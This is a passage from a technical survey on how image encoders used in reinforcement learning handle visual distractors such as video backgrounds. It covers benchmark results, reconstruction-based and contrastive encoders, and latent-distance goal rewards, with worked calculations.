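|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURL | 726 | 520 | 604 | 72 |
| RAD | 735 | 545 | 575 | 132 |
| PAD | 798 | 632 | 724 | 165 |
| SODA | 877 | 797 | 827 | 527 |

RAD lost more than three quarters of its return when video replaced the floor as well as the sky. Hansen and Wang found that the baseline agents tended to rely on visual features such as shadows, which can correlate with the reward in the training scene but be absent from the test scene. A shadow on the floor moves with the walker, so training on the true reward can encourage an encoder to use it. The hard video test removes both the floor and the shadow.

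Another test used a simulated robot arm that has to push a yellow cube onto a red disc. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step with the cube on the disc and a small penalty that grows with the distance between them. An episode has 50 steps, so a return of 25 means the cube was in place for more than half of it. SAC with random cropping scored 14.5 in the training scene, 7.2 with new colours and 0.9 with video backgrounds. SODA scored 21.3, 18.0 and 13.9 in the same conditions. The test scenes also varied the camera, lighting and textures, so the video background alone does not account for the whole drop.

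This task resembles the pushing example with the photograph, except that the simulator measures the distance between the cube and the disc directly. A new background can therefore make the agent push wrongly, but it can't distort that measurement.

### Learning from recordings

*DMC-VB* (Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that learn from recorded data rather than live practice. It has a million steps for each combination of task, distractor setting and skill of the recorded agent. The tasks are walker walking, cheetah running, humanoid walking, and a four-legged ant finding a green sphere in seven mazes. On the first three tasks, the static setting keeps the background image, camera position and agent colour fixed within each episode. The dynamic setting has a moving camera and a video of falling objects. In the mazes, the floors and walls change colour and texture. Tests use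 new distractors of the same kind as those in training.

The main experiment compares encoders trained in different ways. Ortiz and colleagues first trained an encoder on the recordings with one objective, then froze it and trained a small policy network on top by behavioural cloning, which means copying the recorded actions. For comparison, they also trained the encoder and policy together by cloning. Most of these agents never used the recorded reward, but the policy learned what mattered from the expert's actions. The table gives average returns with expert recordings.

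| How the encoder learned | Walker, clean | Walker, static | Walker, dynamic | Cheetah, clean | Cheetah, static | Cheetah, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together with the policy, by cloning | 948 | 932 | 913 | 861 | 493 | 329 |
| Predicting the action between two images | 947 | 924 | 883 | 824 | 447 | 250 |
| Reconstruction | 932 | 529 | 294 | 543 | 194 | 228 |
| Latent prediction | 59 | 23 | 33 | 155 | 27 | 13 |
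| DINO, pretrained on general images | 594 | 75 | 33 | 254 | 3 | 120 |

Each score is the best from repeated tests during training, so all are somewhat inflated. The encoder trained together with the policy did best overall, and the action-prediction encoder came close on the walker. The reconstruction encoder matched both on the clean walker but lost about two thirds of its return in the dynamic setting. Pretraining gave no advantage with the full expert data, with or without distractors. It helped when Ortiz and colleagues cut the expert data to 20 episodes and pretrained the encoder on a larger set of mediocre recordings, most clearly with distractors.

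Latent prediction already failed on the clean walker, so its low scores do not measure the effect of distractors. The same caution partly applies to DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. Ortiz and colleagues had to pad their 64 × 64 images to the 224 × 224 size that DINO accepts, so the scene filled only about 8% of the input. This makes the result a poor test of what a large pretrained encoder can do.

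Ortiz and colleagues also trained one network to redraw the camera image from the frozen encoders' latents and another to estimate the body's state, such as joint angles and speeds. In the scenes with distractors, the cloning and action-prediction encoders gave the most accurate estimates of the body's state but the worst images, which lacked the background objects and the agent's changing colour. The reconstruction encoder gave the best images but less accurate state estimates. These results are stronger evidence about the latents than the returns are, because they show directly that some encoders had kept the distractors and others had mostly dropped them.

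With dynamic distractors, policies cloned from images still score lower than policies that read the body state directly. On the walker, cloning from images reached 913, compared with 960 from the state. On the humanoid, it reached 82, compared with 780. Without distractors, the humanoid score from images was 587, so the task was already difficult from images, and distractors then removed most of the remaining performance.

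### Where scores stand in 2026

Scores on the DMControl Generalization Benchmark have risen substantially. In *MaDi*, Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues (2024) added a small network that dims irrelevant parts of the image before the image reaches the encoder. On the hard video test, it averaged 632 over Hansen and Wang's five tasks, against 461 for SVEA, an earlier method that trains the value function on a mix of clean and altered images. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) reports averages over five tasks of 797 on the hard video test and 806 on the hard colour test. An earlier method, FTR, had reached 762 on video.

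The system behind the 2026 figure learned to remove distracting backgrounds by training on image pairs that included benchmark images, whereas Hansen and Wang's agents trained only on the clean scene. Its score is therefore better evidence of how well it handles a known type of distractor than of how well it handles a new one.

Comparisons between papers are also less reliable than they appear from the published tables. Grooten and colleagues reran SODA on the easy video test with the benchmark's default settings, the same number of training steps and five runs. They measured 479 on walker walking and 215 on cart-pole swing-up, where Hansen and Wang had reported 768 and 758. RAD's scores instead rose from 606 to 726 on walker walking and from 373 to 658 on cart-pole swing-up. These differences between two evaluations of the same method are larger than most of the improvements that separate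 newer methods.

The Distracting Control Suite has no single current score, partly because researchers use different versions of it. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) uses the easy level with all three distractors moving. Agents train for 500,000 steps with four DAVIS videos and are tested on four others. The continued use of the easy level after five years suggests that the harder levels have not become routine tests. *TaskSense* (2026) uses only moving natural backgrounds, also from DAVIS. Its method matches DreamerV3, a widely used agent that learns a world model by reconstruction, on the clean tasks and does substantially better with the backgrounds. Results with backgrounds alone do not show how well a method handles all three distractors, since the 2021 results were much worse when the distractors were combined.

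*StarWM* (2026) describes two versions of the hard video test that use the same clips. One plays each clip normally, and the other shows a random frame from the clip at every step. The random version has the same visual clutter but no predictable motion, so comparing the two separates the effect of clutter from the effect of predictable motion. Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison between noise and video in 2018, but their two backgrounds differed in appearance as well as in motion.

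### What the true reward adds

In most of these benchmarks, the agent's reward does not depend on the distractor, which trains the encoder to disregard it, something a goal-distance encoder never learns to do. In the SAC agents that Stone and colleagues used, training changes the encoder only to improve the value function. If a block is on its target, the true reward is the same whether the tablecloth is plain or checked, so the value function has to give both images the same value. Any latent dimension that responds to the cloth makes that harder, so training pushes the network to disregard the cloth.

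In the earlier worked example, by contrast, the latent-distance reward made holding the block on its target worth 0 on the plain cloth and −200 on the checked one, so a value function trained on that reward has to respond to the cloth to be accurate. Grooten and colleagues define a distraction as a pixel that can take any value without changing the optimal policy or the optimal value. The cloth's pixels fit this definition under the true reward, but not under a latent-distance reward whose encoder registers the cloth, because changing the cloth changes the value by 200.

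The true reward teaches an agent to ignore irrelevant things only if they vary during training. A background that never changes gives the agent no evidence that it is irrelevant, however good the reward is. Grooten and colleagues tested a dimming network that learns from the value function's error alone. When trained on unaltered images of clean scenes, it averaged 183 on the hard video test, against 175 for plain SAC. When trained on images blended with random photographs, it averaged 664, against 481 for SVEA, which used the same blended images.

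The experiments in which agents trained on clean scenes therefore come closer to the situation of a goal-distance encoder that was never trained on images of a checked cloth. They suggest that natural video backgrounds are much more harmful than new colours, and that even a small change in camera position can hurt performance. But in these experiments, training on the true reward had already pushed the encoder towards features that matter for the task.

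A policy can also learn to ignore parts of the latent, which a Euclidean distance cannot do. If one number in the latent encodes the block's position and another encodes the cloth, a policy network can learn to give the second number no weight, but the distance always includes both. An encoder can therefore support a good policy under distractors even when its distance to a goal image is nearly useless. In Ortiz and colleagues' experiments with frozen encoders, the policy on top of the reconstruction encoder lost two thirds of its return on the walker, even though it had 400,000 training updates in which to learn which parts of the latent to ignore.

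With the true reward, Stone and colleagues' agents lost less to a moving background than to a fixed one when the background was the only distractor. At the easy level, QT-Opt with RAD kept 87% of its clean score with the moving background and 60% with the fixed one. Movement gives the encoder more examples of what to disregard. With a latent-distance reward, the order might reverse, because a fixed background can be less harmful than a moving one, as the earlier formula showed. The distracting-control results therefore can't establish which is worse for a goal-image reward.

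A low return does not necessarily mean that the latent distance is poor, either. The task may be hard to learn from images, as with the humanoid, or the policy may drift into situations the recordings do not cover. The benchmarks are useful for identifying distractors that may disturb an encoder, but neither a high nor a low return shows how good the latent distance is.

A more direct measurement compares the latents themselves. *GIRL* (2026), which uses DINOv2 to guide a world model on tasks with natural video backgrounds, claims that changing only the background moves DINOv2's summary vector much less than the agent's own movement over a moderate number of steps does. In the earlier formula, this would make the distractor gap much smaller than the task gap, as a latent-distance reward requires.

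If the claim holds widely, it would favour the summary vector for scenes where the task depends only on the agent's posture. The vector looks less promising for pushing tasks. Zhou and colleagues' planner pushed blocks far less reliably with it than with the full grid of patches. Sakib and colleagues found that DINOv2 features respond far more to the robot's hand than to the object, so an encoder that is insensitive to the background can still be a poor measure of whether the object is nearing its goal.

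Testing the distance as a planning cost requires a different kind of benchmark. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) provides a platform for planning towards a goal observation while the experimenter changes colours, shapes, lighting or physical properties. The experimenter must also choose whether to render the goal image with the new background or the old one. Most of the distractor gap may vanish if the goal image has the new background, because it then matches the background the planner observes, whereas the old background creates a goal mismatch.

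## Encoders trained to reconstruct images

An encoder with a reconstruction objective is trained together with a decoder that reconstructs each image from its latent. The training data contains only images, with no labels for the block and no description of the task. If the tablecloth changes from one training image to the next, the latent has to encode the cloth as well as the block.

### What the loss measures

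The encoder that Nair and colleagues trained in 2018 belongs to a variational autoencoder (VAE). It gives each latent number a mean and a variance, training draws a random latent z from those Gaussians, and the decoder redraws the image s from z. Training minimises

L = −E[log p(s | z)] + β D_KL(q(z | s) ‖ p(z))

The term with log p is the reconstruction error, which is large when the decoder gives the true image a low probability. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the encoder's Gaussians q(z | s) differ from a reference Gaussian p(z) with mean 0 and variance 1. It grows as the latent carries more information about the image, and β sets its weight. After training, the mean of q(z | s) serves as the latent.

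The decoder predicts each pixel separately given z, so the reconstruction error is a sum with one term per pixel. If the decoder assumes Gaussian pixel noise of variance ν, each term is that pixel's squared error divided by 2ν, plus a constant. Nair and colleagues used a per-pixel cross-entropy, which is also summed over pixels. Neither loss gives extra weight to pixels that matter for the task, so a feature's effect on the loss depends on how many pixels it changes and how strongly.

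### A lamp against a small object

The effect is easiest to calculate for a linear autoencoder, whose encoder and decoder each only multiply by a matrix. With k latent numbers and a squared-error loss, the best linear autoencoder keeps the k directions along which the training images vary most, where a direction is a pattern of pixels that change together.

Take grey images whose pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A lamp brightens or dims 3,000 background pixels together, typically by 0.1 from their average. A small object sits in one of two places, equally often. Moving it alters 40 other pixels by 0.6 each, the 20 it uncovers and the 20 it covers, so each of these pixels is always 0.3 from its average. The variances along the two directions are

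lamp: 3,000 × 0.1² = 30
object: 40 × 0.3² = 3.6

With a single latent number, the autoencoder stores the lamp's state and draws the object as a blur between its two positions. It would store the object's position instead only if the lamp's typical change were below √(3.6 / 3,000) ≈ 0.035.

An object that can be anywhere is harder to encode. If it has ten separate possible places, its variance is split equally across nine directions, with 0.72 in each, so a linear encoder needs nine latent numbers to record where it is. A non-linear encoder can record its position on the table in two numbers, but this removes at most about 6.5 of the error, still far less than the lamp's 30.

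The pixels also have to change together for the encoder to store the change. If the same 3,000 pixels flickered independently by 0.1, like television static, the total variance would again be 30, but it would be spread over 3,000 directions, with a variance of 0.01 in each. Storing any one direction would remove almost no error, so the encoder would leave out the static.

Because of the divergence term, a linear VAE keeps a direction only if the variance λ along it exceeds βν. The latent's variance along that direction is then 1 − βν/λ. The table uses βν = 1.

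| What varies | Variance in pixel space | Variance in the latent |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 30 | 0.97 |
| Object, two places | 3.6 | 0.72 |
| Object, ten places | 0.72 in each of nine directions | 0 (dropped) |

A VAE therefore either drops the object or gives it a weight similar to the lamp's in the latent distance, rather than weighting the lamp eight times as heavily. In the two-place case, moving the object the whole way changes the latent by 1.70, and a lamp that differs from the goal image by twice its typical change shifts the latent by 1.97. A video background is worse because it contains many shared patterns, and each one the encoder keeps adds to the squared distance. With 20 such patterns, two unrelated frames would differ by about 40 in squared distance, compared with 2.9 for the object's whole move. Lowering β can bring back a dropped object, but the encoder then also keeps fainter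 background patterns.

Without the divergence term, even the scale of the latent is arbitrary, because the encoder can stretch or mix the latent numbers and the decoder can undo the change. Nair and colleagues found that distances in an ordinary autoencoder's latent space often did not produce meaningful behaviour.

### Where a plain autoencoder was enough

Nair and colleagues called their 2018 method reinforcement learning with imagined goals (RIG). It first moved the arm at random and recorded images, 100 for a reaching task and 10,000 each for pushing one puck, pushing two pucks, opening a door, and picking up a ball. A VAE learned from these images, and the agent then trained on the practice goals and latent-distance reward described earlier, without access to the true positions.

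In simulation, Nair and colleagues' method performed almost as well as an agent that used the true positions for both its input and its reward. It did better than that agent when there were two pucks, which Nair and colleagues think was probably because the reward from true positions had local optima where learning got stuck. On the physical arm, reaching took about 10,000 samples, or an hour of practice, and pushing took about 25,000.

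The calculation explains why this worked. The camera and table never changed, so the background had no variance and took up no room in the latent. Almost all the variance came from the arm and the objects, which were what the task was about. Nair and colleagues did vary the number of pucks. They trained with two and tested with zero, one or two, and performance did not drop. But that test only removed objects and added no new feature for the encoder to represent.

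### Moving the fixed scene out of the latent

In *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning*, Nair, Pong and colleagues (2019) gave the puck a random colour at the start of each simulated attempt, and RIG never improved on its initial random policy. Colour is a static distractor here, since the puck only has to reach a position. It can also make practice goals impossible to reach, because a goal drawn from the VAE may show a red puck when the puck on the table is blue.

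Their repair, CC-RIG, gives the autoencoder the first image of the attempt, s₀, as context. A separate encoder turns s₀ into a context latent z_c, and the main encoder turns the current image into z while also receiving z_c. The loss becomes

L = −E[log p(s | z, z_c)] + β D_KL(q(z | s, s₀) ‖ p(z)) − log p(s₀ | z_c)

The divergence term penalizes information only in z, and an extra decoder ensures that s₀ can be reconstructed from z_c. The loss is therefore lowest when z_c encodes everything that stays fixed during an attempt, such as the colour of the puck, and z encodes only what moves.

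The agent acts on the pair (z, z_c), and every goal it practises has the form (z_g, z_c), with the context of the current attempt. The context then cancels out of the reward:

‖(z, z_c) − (z_g, z_c)‖ = ‖z − z_g‖

In the earlier decomposition of the distance, this sets the distractor gap to zero for anything that the autoencoder has moved into the context.

With random puck colours, CC-RIG approached the performance of an agent given the true positions. In a navigation task with a randomly coloured robot and 15 possible wall arrangements, CC-RIG also approached the performance of such an agent, though more slowly, while RIG levelled off at a poor score.

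The evidence from the physical robot is weaker. Nair and colleagues trained on about three hours of interaction with 20 objects, followed by a little more practice. Over ten attempts each, the object's median distance from its goal was 17.1 cm with RIG and 14.0 cm with CC-RIG, with a spread of 7 to 8 cm. On objects the robot had never handled, CC-RIG's median was 11.5 cm. The gain is clearer in a larger sample of 40 attempts, where the average error in the camera image fell from 94 pixels to 57.

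This repair works for features that stay fixed during an attempt and look the same in the goal image. If a person walks behind the table, the first image does not show where the person will be later, so z has to record the person's position. The distance then includes that position, as it would in an ordinary VAE. Nair and colleagues tested the repair only on variation that stayed fixed during an attempt.

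A goal mismatch causes a different problem, because the program computes the latent of a real goal photograph g from g and s₀ together. The main encoder was trained only on pairs of images from the same attempt, so it never received a photograph with a plain cloth paired with a first image with a checked cloth. It may still return the block's position correctly for such a pair, but the loss doesn't require it to, and Nair and colleagues report no test of this case.

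Their treatment of daylight has the same limit. They altered the colours of the first and current images together, so that brightness became part of the context. This prepares the encoder for a dark room only if the goal photograph is dark too. The safest procedure is to photograph the goal in the scene just before the attempt.

### Distractors that spoil practice goals

An agent that chooses its own practice goals can also waste its training on a distractor. *GRIMGEP* (Kovač, Laversanne-Finot and Oudeyer, 2020) studied this in three simulated rooms with 14 objects, including a television that the agent can switch on. Once on, the television shows a random photograph from a collection of 50,000 and changes it with probability 0.1 at every step. The agent cannot choose the photograph, so a goal image with a particular photograph on the screen is almost impossible to reach.

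The reward came from a VAE's latents, as in RIG. The two algorithms tested, Skewfit and CountBased, choose practice goals from past camera images and favour unusual ones. Skewfit favours images to which the VAE gives a low probability, and CountBased favours images whose coarse 3 × 3 version has rarely occurred. A switched-on television constantly produces unusual images. Both algorithms also use these preferences to pick the VAE's training images, so the VAE trains on more and more television pictures.

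GRIMGEP adds a filter based on learning progress. It groups past images into clusters, using features from a pretrained object detector, and records how well the agent has reached goals in each cluster over time. A cluster's absolute learning progress is the difference between its average reward in the older half of this record and in the newer half. The agent keeps failing to reach goals with television pictures, so progress in their cluster stays near zero and the agent rarely picks it. The novelty rule then chooses a goal within the selected cluster.

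The score below, averaged over 15 runs, ranges from 0 to 1 and compares the objects visible in the agent's final view with those in the goal image. Skewfit's exponent α sets how strongly it prefers novelty, from 0 (not at all) to −1.

| Algorithm | Score alone | Television goals alone | Score with GRIMGEP | Television goals with GRIMGEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CountBased | 0.15 | 80% | 0.48 | 10% |
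| Skewfit, α = −0.25 | 0.33 | 45% | 0.52 | 10% |
| Skewfit, α = −0.75 | 0.37 | 23% | 0.54 | 15% |

None of the 20 test goals showed the television, which was off at the start of each attempt. The low scores therefore reflect poor practice on everything else, including skills the agents had learned and then lost. Kovač and colleagues also tried choosing clusters at random. This also avoided the television, but the agent hardly got beyond the objects near its starting point, so learning progress mainly helped the agent explore further.

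GRIMGEP changes which goals the agent practises but not the latent distance, so a goal image with a picture on the television would still produce a misleading reward. Its filter also relies on this distance to measure progress.

### World models that redraw the scene

Dreamer (2020) is an agent that learns a world model with a decoder and trains its policy on futures the model predicts. Its encoder learns from reconstructing the image, predicting the true reward, and predicting the next latent. *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) measured how much performance this combination loses when driving videos play behind simulated robots. The agents received the true reward, with no goal image.

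Fu and colleagues first trained Dreamer on the running cheetah with networks of half, normal and double size. In the clean scene, network size hardly affected the scores. With video in the background, scores were much lower and rose with network size, though the cheetah's movement was no harder to describe than before. They concluded that the extra capacity was being used to represent the background.

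The video replaced 63% of the pixels in the walker task, 77% in the hopper and 83% in the cheetah. The table gives average returns for Dreamer and for the paper's method, Task Informed Abstractions (TIA), when tested in the same kind of scene as in training.

| Task | Pixels replaced | Dreamer, video | TIA, video | Dreamer, white noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker running | 63% | 520 | 625 | 738 |
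| Hopper standing | 77% | 184 | 596 | 770 |
| Cheetah running | 83% | 326 | 557 | 755 |

Without a distractor, Dreamer scored 728 on the walker and 876 on the cheetah, so the video reduced its return by 29% and 63%. The drop was larger on the task where the video covered more of the image, but the tasks also differ in other ways. White noise in the background did far less harm than video. This is consistent with the linear calculation, because noise has no shared pattern for the latent to store.

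TIA trains two world models side by side, a task model and a distractor model. Each has its own latent and redraws the image, giving drawings ô⁺ and ô⁻. A learned mask M, with a value between 0 and 1 at every pixel, combines them:

ô = M ⊙ ô⁺ + (1 − M) ⊙ ô⁻

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Both models learn to make the combined drawing accurate. The task model must also predict the reward. A further small network tries to predict the reward from the distractor model's latent, and the distractor model learns to make that prediction fail. The distractor model also has to redraw the whole image by itself, since it could otherwise satisfy the other conditions by storing nothing. The policy then uses only the task latent.

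TIA's two models could divide the image reconstruction between them in any way, and only the reward determines which one represents the cheetah's body. Fu and colleagues report that this can fail early in training, when a random policy earns sparse and noisy rewards. The distractor model can end up reconstructing the whole image, leaving the task model without the body. Or the task model can reconstruct everything, which reduces TIA to a smaller Dreamer. They avoided both outcomes by tuning two loss weights for each control task, and they expect performance to drop when rewards are very sparse.

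TIA's method becomes circular when an agent's only reward is the latent distance. That reward can vary with the tablecloth, so the method would assign the cloth to the task model. The split needs a signal from outside the encoder, such as images that a person has marked as success or failure. *CF-JEPA* (2026) plans towards a goal image without needing a reward. It separates what the agent's actions influence from what changes by itself, and it has no decoder.

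The gains over Dreamer were noisy. Over five runs, the difference at one million steps had a p-value of 0.014 on the hopper, 0.052 on the walker and 0.061 on the cheetah. Both methods kept their scores when unseen clips of people walking dogs replaced the driving videos. The scores of Dreamer trained in clean scenes dropped, from 876 to 21 on the cheetah.

Fu and colleagues also built a task similar to the pushing example, in which the agent moves a blue block to a red sphere among other moving blocks. Dreamer often confused a yellow block with the blue one in its reconstructions. When trained with two distractors, TIA scored 246 with two present and 233 with three, while Dreamer scored 217 and 192. But when trained with only one distractor and tested with three, TIA scored 186, slightly below Dreamer's 198.

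### Sorting by control as well as reward

In *Denoised MDPs*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) added controllability to the split. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. Their method divides information into four types, according to whether the agent can control it and whether it affects the reward, and keeps only what is both controllable and relevant. In the pushing task, it keeps the block and discards the daylight and the mug, even though the arm can knock the mug aside.

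The project page for Denoised MDPs shows cases where TIA separates signal from noise incorrectly and Denoised MDPs does not. In one, TIA treats the robot's position as noise and the background as signal. In another, its task latent includes the camera's movement. These examples come from the method's inventors, and later comparisons were less favourable. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) found moderate performance and higher variance under distraction. *HarmonyDream* (2023) reports low scores when the colours of the robot's body and the floor also change. It suggests that the reward term has too little weight in the loss to guide the split, and that Denoised MDPs had previously been tested only with distractors in irrelevant parts of the scene.

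*Rethinking State Disentanglement in Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that the original tests of such methods kept the same noise across training episodes, which made the noise easy to isolate. The objection does not fit the TIA paper well, since Fu and colleagues drew a clip for each episode from a pool of 737.

Keeping only the controllable, relevant part can also discard too much. If the block has to land on a tray that slides by itself, the agent can't control the tray, but the tray is essential to the task.

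*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, October 2026) keeps all four types. It starts from a 350-million-parameter world model whose encoder learned by reconstruction, and leaves that encoder and its decoder unchanged. Small networks re-encode the latent into four equal groups. Two groups receive the action, and two must predict the reward. All four together must reproduce the original latent, so the original decoder can still draw the scene. The method then retrains the part of the world model that predicts future latents.

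To test the split, they rendered two tasks twice, with the same movements but different backgrounds, and measured where the latent changed. In the original latent, 44% and 46% of the change fell in the half that corresponds to the reward-irrelevant groups, so the background affected both halves almost equally. After re-encoding, 79% and 74% fell in those groups, leaving about a quarter in the groups that predict the reward.

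Jha and colleagues also tested planning with the cross-entropy method, scoring candidates by predicted reward and using no goal image. On a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1, the re-encoded model averaged 0.199 over ten familiar tasks, compared with 0.175 for the original. On two tasks with new backgrounds, the score rose from 0.088 to 0.175 and from 0.087 to 0.316. These scores are all low, and they ran no significance tests. The original model did about as badly on the same two tasks with the familiar background, at 0.120 and 0.067, so much of the gain probably came from better planning in general. The re-encoded model did worse than the original on all three tasks with a new maze layout.

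### What survives in the latent

The argument for reconstruction is that it discards little. Training an encoder to reconstruct the scene encourages it to keep information about the block, the mug and the tray, even if nobody knew during training which of them would matter. The latent may therefore contain the information needed for a better distance even when the plain distance is poor. *CausalDreamer* supports this, since small networks could separate most of the background from a latent that had mixed it with everything else, without retraining the encoder, although they needed reward labels to do so.

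In the linear example, the correction needs two photographs of the same arrangement under different lamp settings. Subtracting one latent from the other gives a vector v along the lamp's direction in latent space. Removing the part of z − z_g along v leaves exactly the object's part. With a real encoder, this works only to the extent that the lamp shifts the latent by the same vector wherever the object is.

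Training without a decoder can permanently lose relevant information that the agent can't control. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (2026) trained latent-prediction models on scenes with four features, covering every combination of controllable or not and relevant or not. A model trained to favour controllable features failed to keep the relevant feature the agent couldn't control, like the sliding tray. A model that also had to predict the reward kept both relevant features. A simple readout recovered them perfectly but was at chance on the irrelevant ones. The result for the controllability model was unstable, and one training run accounted for most of what that model retained.

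Reconstruction keeps this advantage only while the latent has enough capacity. In the lamp example, a single latent number retains no information about the object, so reweighting the distance cannot recover it. Fu and colleagues saw something similar in Dreamer, whose reconstructions of scenes with video backgrounds reproduced the background but missed the outline of the robot's body.

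## Encoders trained with temporal contrast or latent prediction

An encoder trained without a decoder does not have to keep all the information needed to reconstruct the scene, so it can in principle discard the tablecloth. Whether it discards the cloth or the block depends on which images are compared during training. Temporal contrast and latent prediction both start from two frames of the same video taken a moment apart.

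### Nearby frames as positives

The usual contrastive loss is InfoNCE. Let z be the latent of one frame, z⁺ the latent of a frame shortly after it (the positive), and z₁, z₂, … the latents of other images (the negatives). The loss is

L = −log [ exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) / ( exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) + Σₖ exp(sim(z, zₖ)/τ) ) ]

where sim is cosine similarity and τ, the temperature, is a small constant that sharpens differences. The loss is low when z is much more similar to its positive than to any negative. Training therefore works like a multiple-choice test, in which the encoder has to make the true neighbour stand out.

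Suppose that each recorded attempt has its own tablecloth, that τ is 0.1, and that all 255 negatives come from other attempts. An encoder that registers only the cloth gives the positive a similarity of 1, because the cloth did not change between the two frames. If it places different cloths at right angles, every negative has a similarity of 0. The loss is then

log(1 + 255 / e¹⁰) ≈ 0.012

compared with log 256 ≈ 5.55 for guessing. This encoder has nearly solved the test without registering where any object is.

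An encoder that registers only the block does worse, because blocks in different attempts sometimes lie in the same place. If that happens in 5 of the 255 negatives, those five are as similar to the frame as the positive is, and the loss is about log 6 ≈ 1.79. If an encoder already registers the cloth, adding the block's position can lower the loss by at most 0.012, so the training objective barely rewards it.

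Negatives from the same attempt remove this shortcut. They show the same cloth as the positive, so the cloth-only encoder gives all of them a similarity of 1 and its loss rises to 5.55. Just one such negative alongside 254 from other attempts raises the loss to about 0.70, and the encoder can lower it only by representing something that changes during the attempt.

The choice of negatives matters for a latent-distance reward. If the latent encodes only the cloth, the distance to the goal image is the same wherever the block is, so the reward can't guide the robot toward the goal. That distance is zero if the goal image shows the same cloth as the camera images, and a positive constant if it shows a different one.

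Same-attempt negatives carry a different risk because they encourage the encoder to represent anything that changes over time. A person walking behind the table barely moves between neighbouring frames but is somewhere else ten seconds later, so the person's position separates positives from negatives just as well as the block's does. The arm's pose does too, and the arm usually moves more than the block.

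### A demonstration's latents as the reward

Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Time-Contrastive Networks*, used temporal contrast to build a latent-distance reward for a real robot. They filmed each scene with two cameras at once. For a frame a from one camera, the positive p is the frame that the other camera recorded at the same moment, and the negative n is a similar-looking frame from a different moment of the same sequence. Training enforces

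‖e(a) − e(p)‖² + m < ‖e(a) − e(n)‖²

with a margin m of 0.2. All their negatives came from the same sequence as the positives, so a background that stayed fixed could not serve as a shortcut.

With a second camera, the loss also penalises encoding the background. Suppose a and n come from one camera and p from the other, and the two cameras see different walls. If encoding the wall adds 1 to the squared distance between a and p but nothing to that between a and n, the squared distance between a and n has to be 1.2 instead of 0.2. The encoder can most easily reduce the loss by ignoring the wall. This works only for things that differ between the cameras. A person who is visible to both and moves through the scene is common to a and p but different in n, so the loss favours encoding that person.

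Sermanet and colleagues tested latent distance before they used it as a reward. They trained on 133 short recordings of people pouring liquids, about 11 minutes in all. For each frame of one test video, they found the frame with the nearest latent in another video and measured how far that frame was from the matching stage of the pour. They also checked whether the two frames agreed on facts such as whether liquid was flowing.

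| Encoder | Error in matching stages | Error in pouring facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of frame | 28.1% | 54.2% |
| ImageNet features, no further training | 29.8% | 51.9% |
| Temporal contrast, one camera | 25.8% | 24.3% |
| Temporal contrast, two cameras | 18.8% | 21.4% |

Features from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, matched stages no better than chance. All the trained encoders in the table started from the same ImageNet network, so the contrastive training accounts for the improvement.

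For the robot experiment, the encoder learned from about an hour of video: people pouring, people handling cups in other ways, and robot arms handling cups. The goal was a single video of a person pouring. At each moment t, the reward compared the robot's latent w with the latent v of the demonstration at the same moment:

r = −α‖w − v‖² − β√(γ + ‖w − v‖²)

The squared term gives strong guidance when the two embeddings are far apart, and the square-root term keeps the reward sensitive when they are close. The constants α and β balance the two terms, and γ is a small number.

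With the two-camera encoder, the robot learned to pour consistently after 10 rounds of 10 attempts. It failed with each of the alternatives: the one-camera encoder, plain ImageNet features, and an encoder trained on the order of frames. A separate encoder, trained the same way on recordings of another task, provided the reward for moving plates between dish racks in simulation, and the simulated robot also learned within 10 rounds.

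Sermanet and colleagues tested latent distance as the reward with goal images that did not match the observations. The demonstration showed a human hand pouring liquid, filmed from another viewpoint, while the robot's camera saw a metal arm pouring orange beads. The result is good evidence that contrast across cameras can make latent distance usable despite a large goal mismatch. However, the encoder's training videos contained both hands and robot arms, and the researchers did not add backgrounds that were absent from training. The policy also received the robot's joint angles and speeds. The reward compared each moment with the matching moment of a demonstration, which is easier than comparing every moment with a single final image. Sakib and colleagues found a similar benefit in 2026 from giving their planner goals only 20 steps ahead.

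### Latent prediction and collapse

Latent prediction has no negatives. A predictor p receives the latent z_t of the current frame and the action a_t, and training minimises

L = ‖p(z_t, a_t) − z_{t+1}‖²

Both sides of the comparison are learned, so the encoder can give every image the same latent and the predictor can repeat it. The loss is then zero, but the latent is useless. This is called collapse. In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model on three simple video games with this loss alone. For almost every object, networks trained to read its position from the latents did no better than guessing the average.

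Some methods prevent collapse with a stop-gradient, which treats z_{t+1} as a fixed target and adjusts only the prediction. *Social-JEPA* (2026) proves that once the prediction error is zero, it stays zero under any invertible linear change of the latent, provided the predictor changes to match. For example, the number that encodes the cloth could be multiplied by ten and the one that encodes the block shrunk without changing the loss. The loss therefore does not determine how heavily each feature counts in a distance, so whatever prevents collapse has to determine that too.

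VICReg adds two penalties. The variance term looks at each latent number across a batch of training sequences and adds

max(0, γ − standard deviation)

so that the number has to differ between sequences. The covariance term discourages two latent numbers from carrying the same information. A newer regularizer, SIGReg, pushes the distribution of all latents towards a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction. A latent that meets this condition exactly can still be rotated without violating it, but rotation does not change Euclidean distances, so SIGReg comes closer to fixing the distance.

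Three world models that recur in planning tests differ mainly at this point. Maes and colleagues trained all three within their platform:

- **DINO-WM**, the system of Zhou and colleagues, keeps a pretrained DINOv2 encoder frozen and trains only the predictor, which forecasts the grid of patch latents. A frozen encoder cannot collapse.
- **PLDM** trains encoder and predictor together and produces one vector per image. Besides the prediction loss, it has variance and covariance terms, a term that predicts the action between two frames, and a smoothness term, the mean of ‖z_t − z_{t+1}‖².
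- **LeWorldModel** (LeWM), the model You and colleagues studied, has the same architecture as PLDM but replaces its extra terms with SIGReg, leaving one weight to tune.

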